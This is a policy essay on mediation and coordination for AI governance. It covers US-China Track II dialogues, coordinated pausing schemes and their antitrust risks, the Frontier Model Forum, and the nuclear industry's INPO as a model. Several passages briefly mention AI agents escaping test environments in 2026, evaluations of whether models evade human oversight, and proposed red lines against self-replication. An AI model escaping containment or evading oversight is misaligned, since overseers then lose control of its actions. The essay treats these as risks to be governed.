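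If a go-between calls every government trustworthy, it is right in 40 cases out of 100, and the listener's belief stays at 0.4. An endorsement is informative only if the go-between sometimes withholds it. But the go-between doesn't have to be especially accurate. In this example, vouching still works if the go-between wrongly vouches for 60% of the governments that plan to hold back, because the listener's belief is then exactly 1/2.

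Reassurance does not help if a government would rather cheat than cooperate, as in the earlier example of a pause in AI development. If a go-between convinced one country that the other would pause, the first would only see a good moment to race ahead.

### When governments believe a go-between

Whether a government believes a go-between depends partly on what the go-between wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built two mathematical models of this. Their results look contradictory because each model deals with a different message.

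*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) examines when one side in a dispute can believe a mediator's warning that the other will fight unless given a concession. Mediators who only want to prevent war have a reason to give this warning whether or not it is true, since a larger concession makes war less likely. The listener knows this and ignores the warning. It also has reason to doubt the other side's friends, who want the concession too. It can believe the warning only from a mediator who shares its aims and would have preferred not to concede.

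Kydd illustrates this with two cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered that it wouldn't. The warning was true, but Haig later wrote that he sympathised with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević believed them because he saw Russia as a friend. Two cases can't prove the theory, and Kydd mentions a rival account in which Russia had already stopped supporting Milošević and the invasion threat mattered little.

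For AI, this suggests that Beijing might doubt an American professor who warned that Washington would tighten chip controls unless China reported its AI accidents. It might listen to the same warning from a Chinese executive with good contacts in Washington who badly wanted the chips.

In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) examined mediators who tell one side that the other will keep its word. Favouritism does harm here. A mediator who favoured Washington would warn it if Beijing were dishonest, but would assure Beijing that Washington was honest even if it planned to cheat, so Beijing would learn nothing from the assurance. Mediators who care only about reaching an agreement do no better, because they would vouch for either side, honest or not.

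Kydd found that in a single negotiation, mediators can be honest with both sides only if they would rather have no deal than see either side cheat the other. Suppose a mediator gains 2 if both governments keep their word, loses 3 if one cheats, and gets nothing if there is no deal. The mediator thinks one government has a 30% chance of keeping its word, and expects the other to go along if it hears a good report. Vouching would give the mediator an expected 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5, which is worse than no deal, so the mediator gives a warning instead. The mediator gains by vouching only when that chance is above 60%. A mediator who lost nothing when a government cheated would always gain by vouching, so nobody could learn anything from it.

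A reputation to protect can partly replace such preferences. In another version of Kydd's model, mediators lose all future work once they vouch for a party that then cheats. This keeps mildly biased mediators honest, though not strongly biased ones. It is one of the better arguments for experienced go-betweens, since someone with twenty years of trust to lose will be more careful than someone who plans to mediate only once. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that lying is riskier for mediators from democracies because the press is more likely to catch them.

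In both of Kydd's models, a go-between who wants agreement above all else is not credible. This should worry the organisers of AI dialogues, since many people take part in talks between the United States and China because they badly want the two countries to cooperate. A scientist who sometimes reports back that the other side isn't serious may do more for an eventual agreement than one who always brings good news.

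Go-betweens also need information of their own. If a go-between only repeats what each government tells it, each government will bluff to it just as it would to its rival. Kydd notes that some mediating states can use their intelligence services to get information. In AI talks, a go-between could instead rely on an outside evaluator who had seen the developer's logs, if the developer allowed it.

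### Evidence from wars and crises

Third parties mediated about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to Fey and Ramsay. In *Mediating International Crises* (2003), Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues found that mediated crises were more likely to end in an agreement, and their experiments with human subjects supported this finding. Kydd cites a study of civil wars by the political scientist Barbara Walter in which governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one.

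A mediator's style also seems to matter. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, analysed crises from 1918 to 2001 and compared three styles, roughly the communicator, formulator and manipulator described earlier. Manipulators, who use rewards and threats, had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and whether the crisis subsided. Facilitators, who keep the parties talking and sharing information, did most to reduce tension afterwards. Druckman and Waters (2006), summarising the study in *Research Digest*, call it surprising that mediators who proposed solutions helped produce agreements but did not reduce tension. They suggest combining pressure to end the immediate crisis with facilitation to build goodwill.

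Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, compared biased and neutral mediators using 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Agreements that biased mediators had helped negotiate were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and may hurry the parties into an agreement that leaves out such provisions, whereas biased ones insist on clauses that protect their own side. He measured whether agreements contained clauses that other researchers associate with lasting peace, but did not measure how long the peace lasted.

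Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that mediators who favoured the government were especially good at getting settlements in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. A government fears rebels will exploit the recognition and power they gain from a settlement, and it worries less if the rebels accept a mediator who favours the government.

This contradicts *The Honest Broker* less than it seems to. A biased mediator is often a powerful state that can push its ally into concessions or guarantee the result, and neither requires anyone to trust what it says about the other side's intentions. Svensson also found a use for neutral mediators. In the late 1980s, Sweden mediated between the Palestine Liberation Organization and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and so helped turn the United States from one side's backer into a peacemaker. He thinks teams that combine neutral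 and biased mediators may work particularly well.

The most direct evidence for experience comes from *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, 2020). They studied civil wars from 1989 to 2005 and checked whether the mediating country had an ambassador in the country at war, hosted a mission from the rebels, or had tried to mediate the same war before. Diplomatic ties with one of the parties raised the likelihood of a peace agreement by an estimated 45%, and earlier attempts also helped. Belonging to the same regional organisation made no clear difference, so mediators seem to learn more from direct dealings with the parties than from general familiarity with a region. But even a mediator with every such advantage had only a 17% predicted chance of an agreement in an intense war against strong rebels who wanted self-determination.

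All these comparisons are hard to interpret because mediators don't choose conflicts at random. A speaker quoted in a paper from UCDP, a Swedish research programme on armed conflict, compared mediators to hospitals, where more people die than in student health centres only because the patients are sicker. Skilled mediators often take the hardest conflicts, which makes them look worse than they are. Mediators who come from within a conflict tend to take easier ones, according to Svensson, which may make them look better.

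### From wars to AI

Much of this research concerns governments fighting rebels. Neither the United States nor China is in a rebel group's position, so the advantage of using a go-between who favours the government has no obvious counterpart in AI talks.

No third country can reward or threaten both Washington and Beijing enough to move them. This mostly rules out manipulation, the mediation style that was best at producing agreements. A Singaporean or Swiss go-between could still facilitate talks and propose texts, but the historical evidence suggests that this would do more to calm relations than to produce a treaty.

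Governments in an AI race may also have less reason to accept help than the sides in a stalemated war, where people on both sides die every day. Both governments may believe they gain from every month the race continues, until an accident changes their minds. The usual measure of success in mediation is also too generous for AI agreements, because a government could break a promise about training AI models for a year before anybody noticed, whereas a broken ceasefire is visible within hours.

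The finding about knowledge probably carries over best. Anyone who mediates between the two governments will hear exaggerated claims about AI models, just as mediators do about armies, and someone who has dealt with both governments before is better placed to recognise them. Even this conclusion is tentative, because Hellmüller (2023) describes other scholars' complaints that mediation research is remote from mediators' actual work.

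### Unofficial dialogues on AI

American and Chinese experts have been meeting about AI for much longer than their governments have. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, led it in its early years and issued a joint statement on AI. The dialogue has continued through two changes of administration in Washington.

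Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between two of the dialogue's American participants, attributes this survival to mutual interest. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says the two governments do not trust each other but both fear stumbling into a conflict. In his view, the main benefit is that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials also have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so the experts do some of their work for them, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy". The experts have also produced a shared understanding of terms such as "autonomy".

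Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, describes progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others suddenly achieving a lot. He may well be right, but this makes the dialogue hard to judge, because when a sceptic points to several empty meetings, supporters can answer that the next one could be different.

Another series of dialogues deals mainly with military questions. It met in Thailand in May 2024, while American and Chinese officials were holding their first AI talks in Geneva. Founders Pledge lists its organisers as INHR, a nonprofit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association. The participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes the meeting in unusual detail.

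Chinese participants first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans proposed role-playing exercises between invented countries, including one in which an autonomous weapon hits a plane and kills the other country's pilot, and the attacker says an algorithm went wrong. Both groups realised that nobody would believe this unless the attacker could already show how it had built and tested the weapon. They moved on to definitions and found that they had meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapon". They then worked on standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

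The talks were sometimes impolite. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level and, when the Americans protested, asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Still, an American who hears such a remark in private learns something about the work ahead that they wouldn't learn from a joint communiqué.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023, bring together scientists rather than former generals. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. Founders Pledge, which recommends funding the organisation behind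 these dialogues, thinks such joint statements can reassure each country that it won't fall behind by taking the risks seriously.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, mostly passes on information. It publishes English reports on Chinese AI safety research and policy, works with Chinese developers on risk management, and has organised safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By the logic of Kydd's 2003 model, a Chinese developer might take a warning about its models more seriously from Concordia than from an American official, who would want Chinese companies to slow down whatever the risk. Foreign readers, though, may wonder how freely a Beijing organisation can criticise its own government.

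### What reached governments

The participants in Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them again afterwards. One told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. They probably do, since Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans have to theirs. These ties may limit what they can say, but they also make it more likely that somebody in power will hear what they learned.

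Both sides also assume that intelligence officers are listening. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that this was fine because the Americans wanted to pass on information, and a Chinese intelligence report would deliver it faster. This works for reassurance, but not for anything the speaker needs to keep secret.

A participant also claimed that without unofficial dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials first needed to become comfortable with the subject. The claim is plausible, but the participant is anonymous and has an interest in it being true. By the time of the meeting, ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year and Britain had just held an AI safety summit that China attended, so the presidents had other reasons to discuss AI.

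There is better evidence of a failure. Hass calls the official talks in Geneva in 2024 "shambolic", because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Go-betweens are supposed to compare expectations in advance, and by then Brookings and Tsinghua had been talking for about five years. Their dialogue may have helped in other ways, but it didn't prevent this mismatch. For the next official round, it would help if one participant from each country wrote down what their government expects and the two exchanged lists a month before.

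Unofficial dialogues can be most useful when official ones stop, as several did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Professors can keep meeting at such times if their governments let them, but they have to be careful about their status. The Logan Act, an American law of 1799, makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime. Guest and colleagues also warn that officials may see participants as meddling in foreign policy.

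The dialogues are cheap compared with other diplomacy. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost at $100,000 to $300,000 per session. It defends spending some of this on good hotels and evening drinks, because Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly at the bar.

### What experts can discuss without leaking secrets

A dialogue on AI safety could make AI more dangerous if participants explained how to build stronger systems. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, distinguishes two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's or company's systems already are.

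IAPS considers many subjects unlikely to cause either. Participants can compare how companies assess risk before releasing a model and what each country has learned from its regulations. They can also discuss what research should stay unpublished, which limits no developer should cross, and how an accident might become a catastrophe.

Technical safety research needs more care, since some methods make models more useful as well as safer. Founders Pledge gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This can reduce harmful behaviour, but it also makes the model a better product. IAPS therefore recommends methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting unusual behaviour or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

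For example, IAPS would let experts share technical details of tests for whether a model can evade human oversight, but for testing in general it mentions only the governance framework. This makes sense because a test for evasion mostly helps people trying to catch it, while tests for other dangerous skills can show how to build them, which is the problem Sheehan raised.

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics and to invite people who will follow them. They also favour inviting participants from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers, and holding it somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland. Current employees of frontier developers know the most about recent failures, but their employers may not let them attend if a rival could pick up a training technique. The company could clear a written account of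 a failure in advance, and an engineer could then answer questions about that account only.

This would still leave out the most sensitive evidence, including unrepaired weaknesses. An unofficial dialogue can work out what an accident report should contain, but the two governments would have to exchange a report on an ongoing danger through a secure official channel.

### The Pugwash conferences

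People who defend AI dialogues often point to Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The first, in 1957, brought 22 scientists to the village of Pugwash in Canada. Pugwash and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Pugwash's best-known contribution concerned nuclear tests. The United States wanted foreign inspectors to check whether a tremor in the Soviet Union was an earthquake or a secret explosion, and the Soviet Union objected. Pugwash scientists suggested sealed "black boxes" that would record seismic waves automatically. Founders Pledge reports that President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

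But governments didn't use the boxes in the treaty that followed, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so nobody had to distinguish them from earthquakes. Founders Pledge still thinks the idea helped restart deadlocked talks. If so, the scientists helped by showing that a technical answer was possible, even though the politicians then chose a simpler one.

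Pugwash could also influence the Soviet government, which seems surprising for a closed state. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, on whose work Founders Pledge relies, found that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, which their own government kept secret from them. Power was so concentrated that an adviser who persuaded the general secretary could overcome opposition from the armed forces and the arms industry. China's political system has a similar structure, and Xi Jinping has centralised it further. Founders Pledge therefore suggests that dialogues might work similarly there, but regards this as a major uncertainty. Such concentrated power also means that years of meetings could be useless if the leader isn't interested.

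Supporters also credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, and possibly the Biological Weapons Convention of the same year. Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes some of these claims hard to evaluate. It is hard to tell, for example, whether Pugwash contributed to the rapprochement between the United States and China. In 1967, Henry Kissinger visited Prague through Pugwash contacts, and a Czech expert with links to intelligence told him that Moscow feared such a rapprochement. Kissinger became national security adviser in 1969 and helped to bring it about. But Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border that year, and any competent adviser might have seen the opportunity without the Prague visit.

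Biological weapons are the hardest case for Pugwash's admirers. After President Nixon gave up the American programme, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, who worked in it before he defected, recalled that the Soviets had no doubt the Americans were continuing in secret. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. That may be right, but Pugwash was meeting throughout those years. The weapons scientists worked in secret, and go-betweens could not reassure people whose government kept them out of the meetings.

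Statistics do little to settle how much unofficial talks achieve. A study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt suggests that official efforts are about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones accompany them. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence, because experts may be more willing to join talks that are already going well.

Organisers of AI dialogues could make their influence easier to check than Pugwash's. After each meeting, they could deposit a dated, sealed list of the proposals they discussed and the officials they planned to brief, to be opened ten years later. Historians could then see which ideas governments had adopted, and which officials had already been working on before the experts met.

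## Who can coordinate companies that compete

AI developers distrust one another too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, staff and investors, and each fears that slowing down would hand the lead to another. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thinks a pause by one developer would only change who is in front, but expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Each company may also think it is more careful than its rivals, which would make falling behind look dangerous as well as expensive. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

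A third party could check that every company had slowed down. It could also spare the companies from dealing with one another directly, which matters because competition law may forbid them to agree on a slowdown.

### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

Two researchers at the think tank GovAI worked out how a pause might begin and end. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

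1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive a notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
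5. The companies resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

Unlike a six-month moratorium, this pause starts and ends with a test result rather than on a set date. But Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions open, including how bad a result must be and which models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause after detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the experts might have agreed less about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

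The scheme has four versions, which differ in who receives the notice in step 3. Felstead (2025) later assessed the legal risk of each version in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | Who sends the notice, and to whom | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The developer publishes its test results for anyone to read | Low |
| Pact between developers | The developer tells the other companies in the pact | High |
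| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests several companies' models and tells all of them | In between |
| Legal requirement | The developer tells a regulator, which alerts the other developers | None |

Only the last version gives a government the right to receive the notice. Under a pact, half a dozen companies could learn before any health ministry that a model can help design a pathogen. No version requires anyone to warn a foreign government, so an international convener would have to add that step, perhaps through the planned channel between Washington and Beijing.

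The companies might also misuse the notice. A leading developer could report a false danger to freeze its rivals, and one that had fallen behind might welcome a pause to catch up. Independent testing makes such misuse harder, and Alaga and Schuett found the mutual auditor particularly promising as an interim measure until governments could pass laws. In 2023 they thought only the group now called METR could do the job. It had already tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company has announced that it would stop if METR found a danger at the other.

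### What competition law allows

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", meaning no justification counts. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output.

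Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between companies, so it does not apply to a company that pauses alone. OpenAI could therefore lawfully pause some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. But a pact among companies to stop developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement among oil producers to pump less.

With a mutual auditor, the companies sign no contract with one another, but one company's failed test still keeps another's product off the market. Felstead thinks that objective tests by an independent auditor would give the companies a reasonable argument for being judged under the rule of reason. But the firm promises, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

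Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

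Other lawyers see more room for cooperation. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed writing safety procedures together and treated any delay as a side effect.

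However, careful wording would not protect a bad agreement. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that wrote a common safety standard could be similarly tempted to do no more than it required.

A court may soon have to decide whether competing AI companies can legally agree to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued those three developers and Anthropic on behalf of subscribers across the United States. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,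 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that they don't object to any company slowing down alone. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, as an early sign of coordination.

The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, since public praise for the same essay on the same day is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But company lawyers are cautious because a lawsuit could be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that an illegal six-month slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $6, for a total of $60 million, which American antitrust law would triple to $180 million. State attorneys general could also sue, and the litigation could last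 for years.

### What a government or a new law would change

Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company's talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He and Amodei could both be right, because comparing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development.

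A slowdown would not become legal just because the government hosted the talks. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies do not gain immunity just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House brought six rival companies together in September 2026, but the accord they signed sets no common pace. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that every signatory already had the safety controls the accord describes.

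The Justice Department can tell companies in advance, in a "business review letter", whether it intends to challenge a plan. It revived these letters in July 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A later administration might change its mind, and subscribers and state governments could still sue a company that relied on such a letter.

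Officials have been wary of going further. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered any worried developer a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that hurt competition.

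Congress could give companies firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data from their systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would protect information sharing but not a pause.

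Another option is to amend a 1993 law on joint research. The law limits liability to actual damages for companies that notify the government, so damages in the hypothetical example would be $60 million. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are limited in time, open to review and linked to a specific danger.

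A legal duty to stop would avoid the antitrust problem more cleanly, because a company that obeys an order is not conspiring with anyone. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill had not had a committee hearing by mid-September. An American law would also leave competition rules elsewhere in place. The European Union and China also ban agreements that restrict competition, so a convener who wanted American, European and Chinese companies to agree on a pace would need permission from all three jurisdictions.

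### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have a coordinating body, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Felstead's 2025 list of members includes neither Musk's company nor any Chinese developer. Chris Meserole, who had led work on AI at Brookings, became the Forum's first executive director in October 2023. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board.

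The Forum supports independent safety research through a fund. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has published little about how the arrangement works.

The Forum's best-known use began in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation. If each company investigated only networks of accounts that sent more than 100,000 suspicious questions a day, a copier could avoid investigation by sending 60,000 to each of the three. By sharing their records, the companies would see 180,000 questions from accounts with the same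 payment details.

Distillation is an easy subject for cooperation because all three companies lose money to copiers and none has to slow down to stop them. Cooperation on it is weaker evidence of whether they would tell one another about their own embarrassing failures. The government may take over part of this work. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill under which federal officials would write guidance on the problem and bring companies together on cyber defence.

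The Forum cannot make a member report an escaped agent, inspect a data centre or stop a training run. It also has no authority over developers that never joined, and a foreign government would have little reason to trust reassurances from a body the companies control. Alaga and Schuett suggested that the Forum could require its members to pause whenever another member's model failed a test. They thought separate agreements with the Forum would probably avoid trouble with competition law, though they stressed they were not antitrust experts. Felstead's analysis of the mutual auditor suggests that some of that risk would remain.

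### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies have a coordinator with much more influence over its members. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

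By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he hired many veterans of the nuclear navy. Utilities also lent INPO some of their staff, who later returned knowing how other plants worked.

INPO's main tool is peer review. About every two years, a team that includes people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant, watching crews work, interviewing staff and reading records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses the result with the utility's chief executive. The heads of the other utilities also hear the ratings, and they have reason to care because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

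Insurance adds financial pressure. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Under American liability law, a serious accident at one reactor can also oblige the owners of all the others to help pay the victims.

This pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism probably carried more weight because the NRC had already closed the plant.

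Safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Over the same period, plants' output rose from less than 60% of capacity to almost 90%. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and owners closed some weak plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, though a good deal of his evidence came from people in the industry.

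INPO has missed serious dangers too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time.

### How AI developers differ from utilities

In 1979 each utility had a monopoly in its own area, and state regulators set its prices. A utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Ohio to run a safer plant. But if Anthropic taught OpenAI how to keep agents inside a test environment, OpenAI might release its next model sooner. INPO did survive when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, although by then its members had cooperated for more than a decade.

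AI developers share some of the blame for one another's accidents, since the escapes of summer 2026 led to demands for rules covering all of them. But their customers can move to a competitor after a scandal, while a household in 1979 could not switch its electric utility. The developers also have no jointly owned insurer, and no American regulator has clear power to shut them down, as the NRC has over nuclear plants.

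The most important difference is that INPO never asked utilities to produce less electricity. A safer plant shut down less often and so sold more power. INPO is therefore a good model for sharing accident reports and reviewing safeguards, but a poor one for limiting the pace of AI development.

The nuclear industry offers some hope for cooperation across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, during the Cold War. It arranges peer reviews between countries. American and Chinese AI developers could begin with similar reviews of how they contain agents during tests, without having to agree on how fast to build.

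### The skills a coordinator needs

An AI coordinator would need reviewers who can read an agent's logs and judge whether it escaped because of poor safety practices or by chance. Borrowing reviewers from the companies is riskier than it was for the nuclear industry's INPO, because an OpenAI engineer who reviewed Anthropic's monitoring would bring valuable ideas back to OpenAI. Former employees and outside evaluators would be safer, especially if they reviewed only containment, monitoring and incident response.

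The coordinator would also need a competition lawyer at meetings. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and keep making their business decisions independently. An engineer could explain how an agent got through a barrier, but the lawyer would have to interrupt a manager who began to mention the next model's release date.

The head of the organisation must be able to tell a chief executive that the company is badly run. Wilkinson had run nuclear submarines, so utility executives could hardly dismiss him as an outsider who didn't understand reactors. A former safety regulator or accident investigator who has learned how AI systems fail might suit the role better than a famous AI researcher who has never shut down an operation.

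Finally, the coordinator needs good judgement about what to keep secret. INPO keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them from the public. Confidentiality makes staff more candid, but it can also hide a danger from the people it threatens. An AI coordinator should therefore agree with its members in advance which findings it will pass to governments and how quickly. If an AI agent enters another organisation's network, for instance, the coordinator could have 24 hours to tell the government of every affected country.

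## Does a convener need neutrality, power or universal membership?

Among the proposed conveners, Switzerland or Singapore could offer relative neutrality, the United States and China have power over the companies that build frontier models, and the UN has universal membership. Their supporters disagree mainly about which of these qualities gets governments to take part, reach agreement and keep their promises.

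Each position implies a prediction. If neutrality matters most, rivals should reject a process that one of them runs. If power matters most, agreements should succeed when the strongest states want them, whoever convenes the talks, and fail when those states stay out. If universal membership matters most, other countries should resist rules written by a small group, and rules that all countries helped write should last longer.

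A rough test is to compare four earlier negotiations by who convened them, who was invited, which powerful states joined and what followed.

### The American plan for atomic energy, 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, put forward a plan for international control at the UN. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to ask for a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it a month later. The Commission had 12 members: the 11 countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

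The Soviet Union insisted that the Commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the General Assembly were closer to Washington than to Moscow, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The General Assembly was open to every country, but it did not look neutral to the Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted there.

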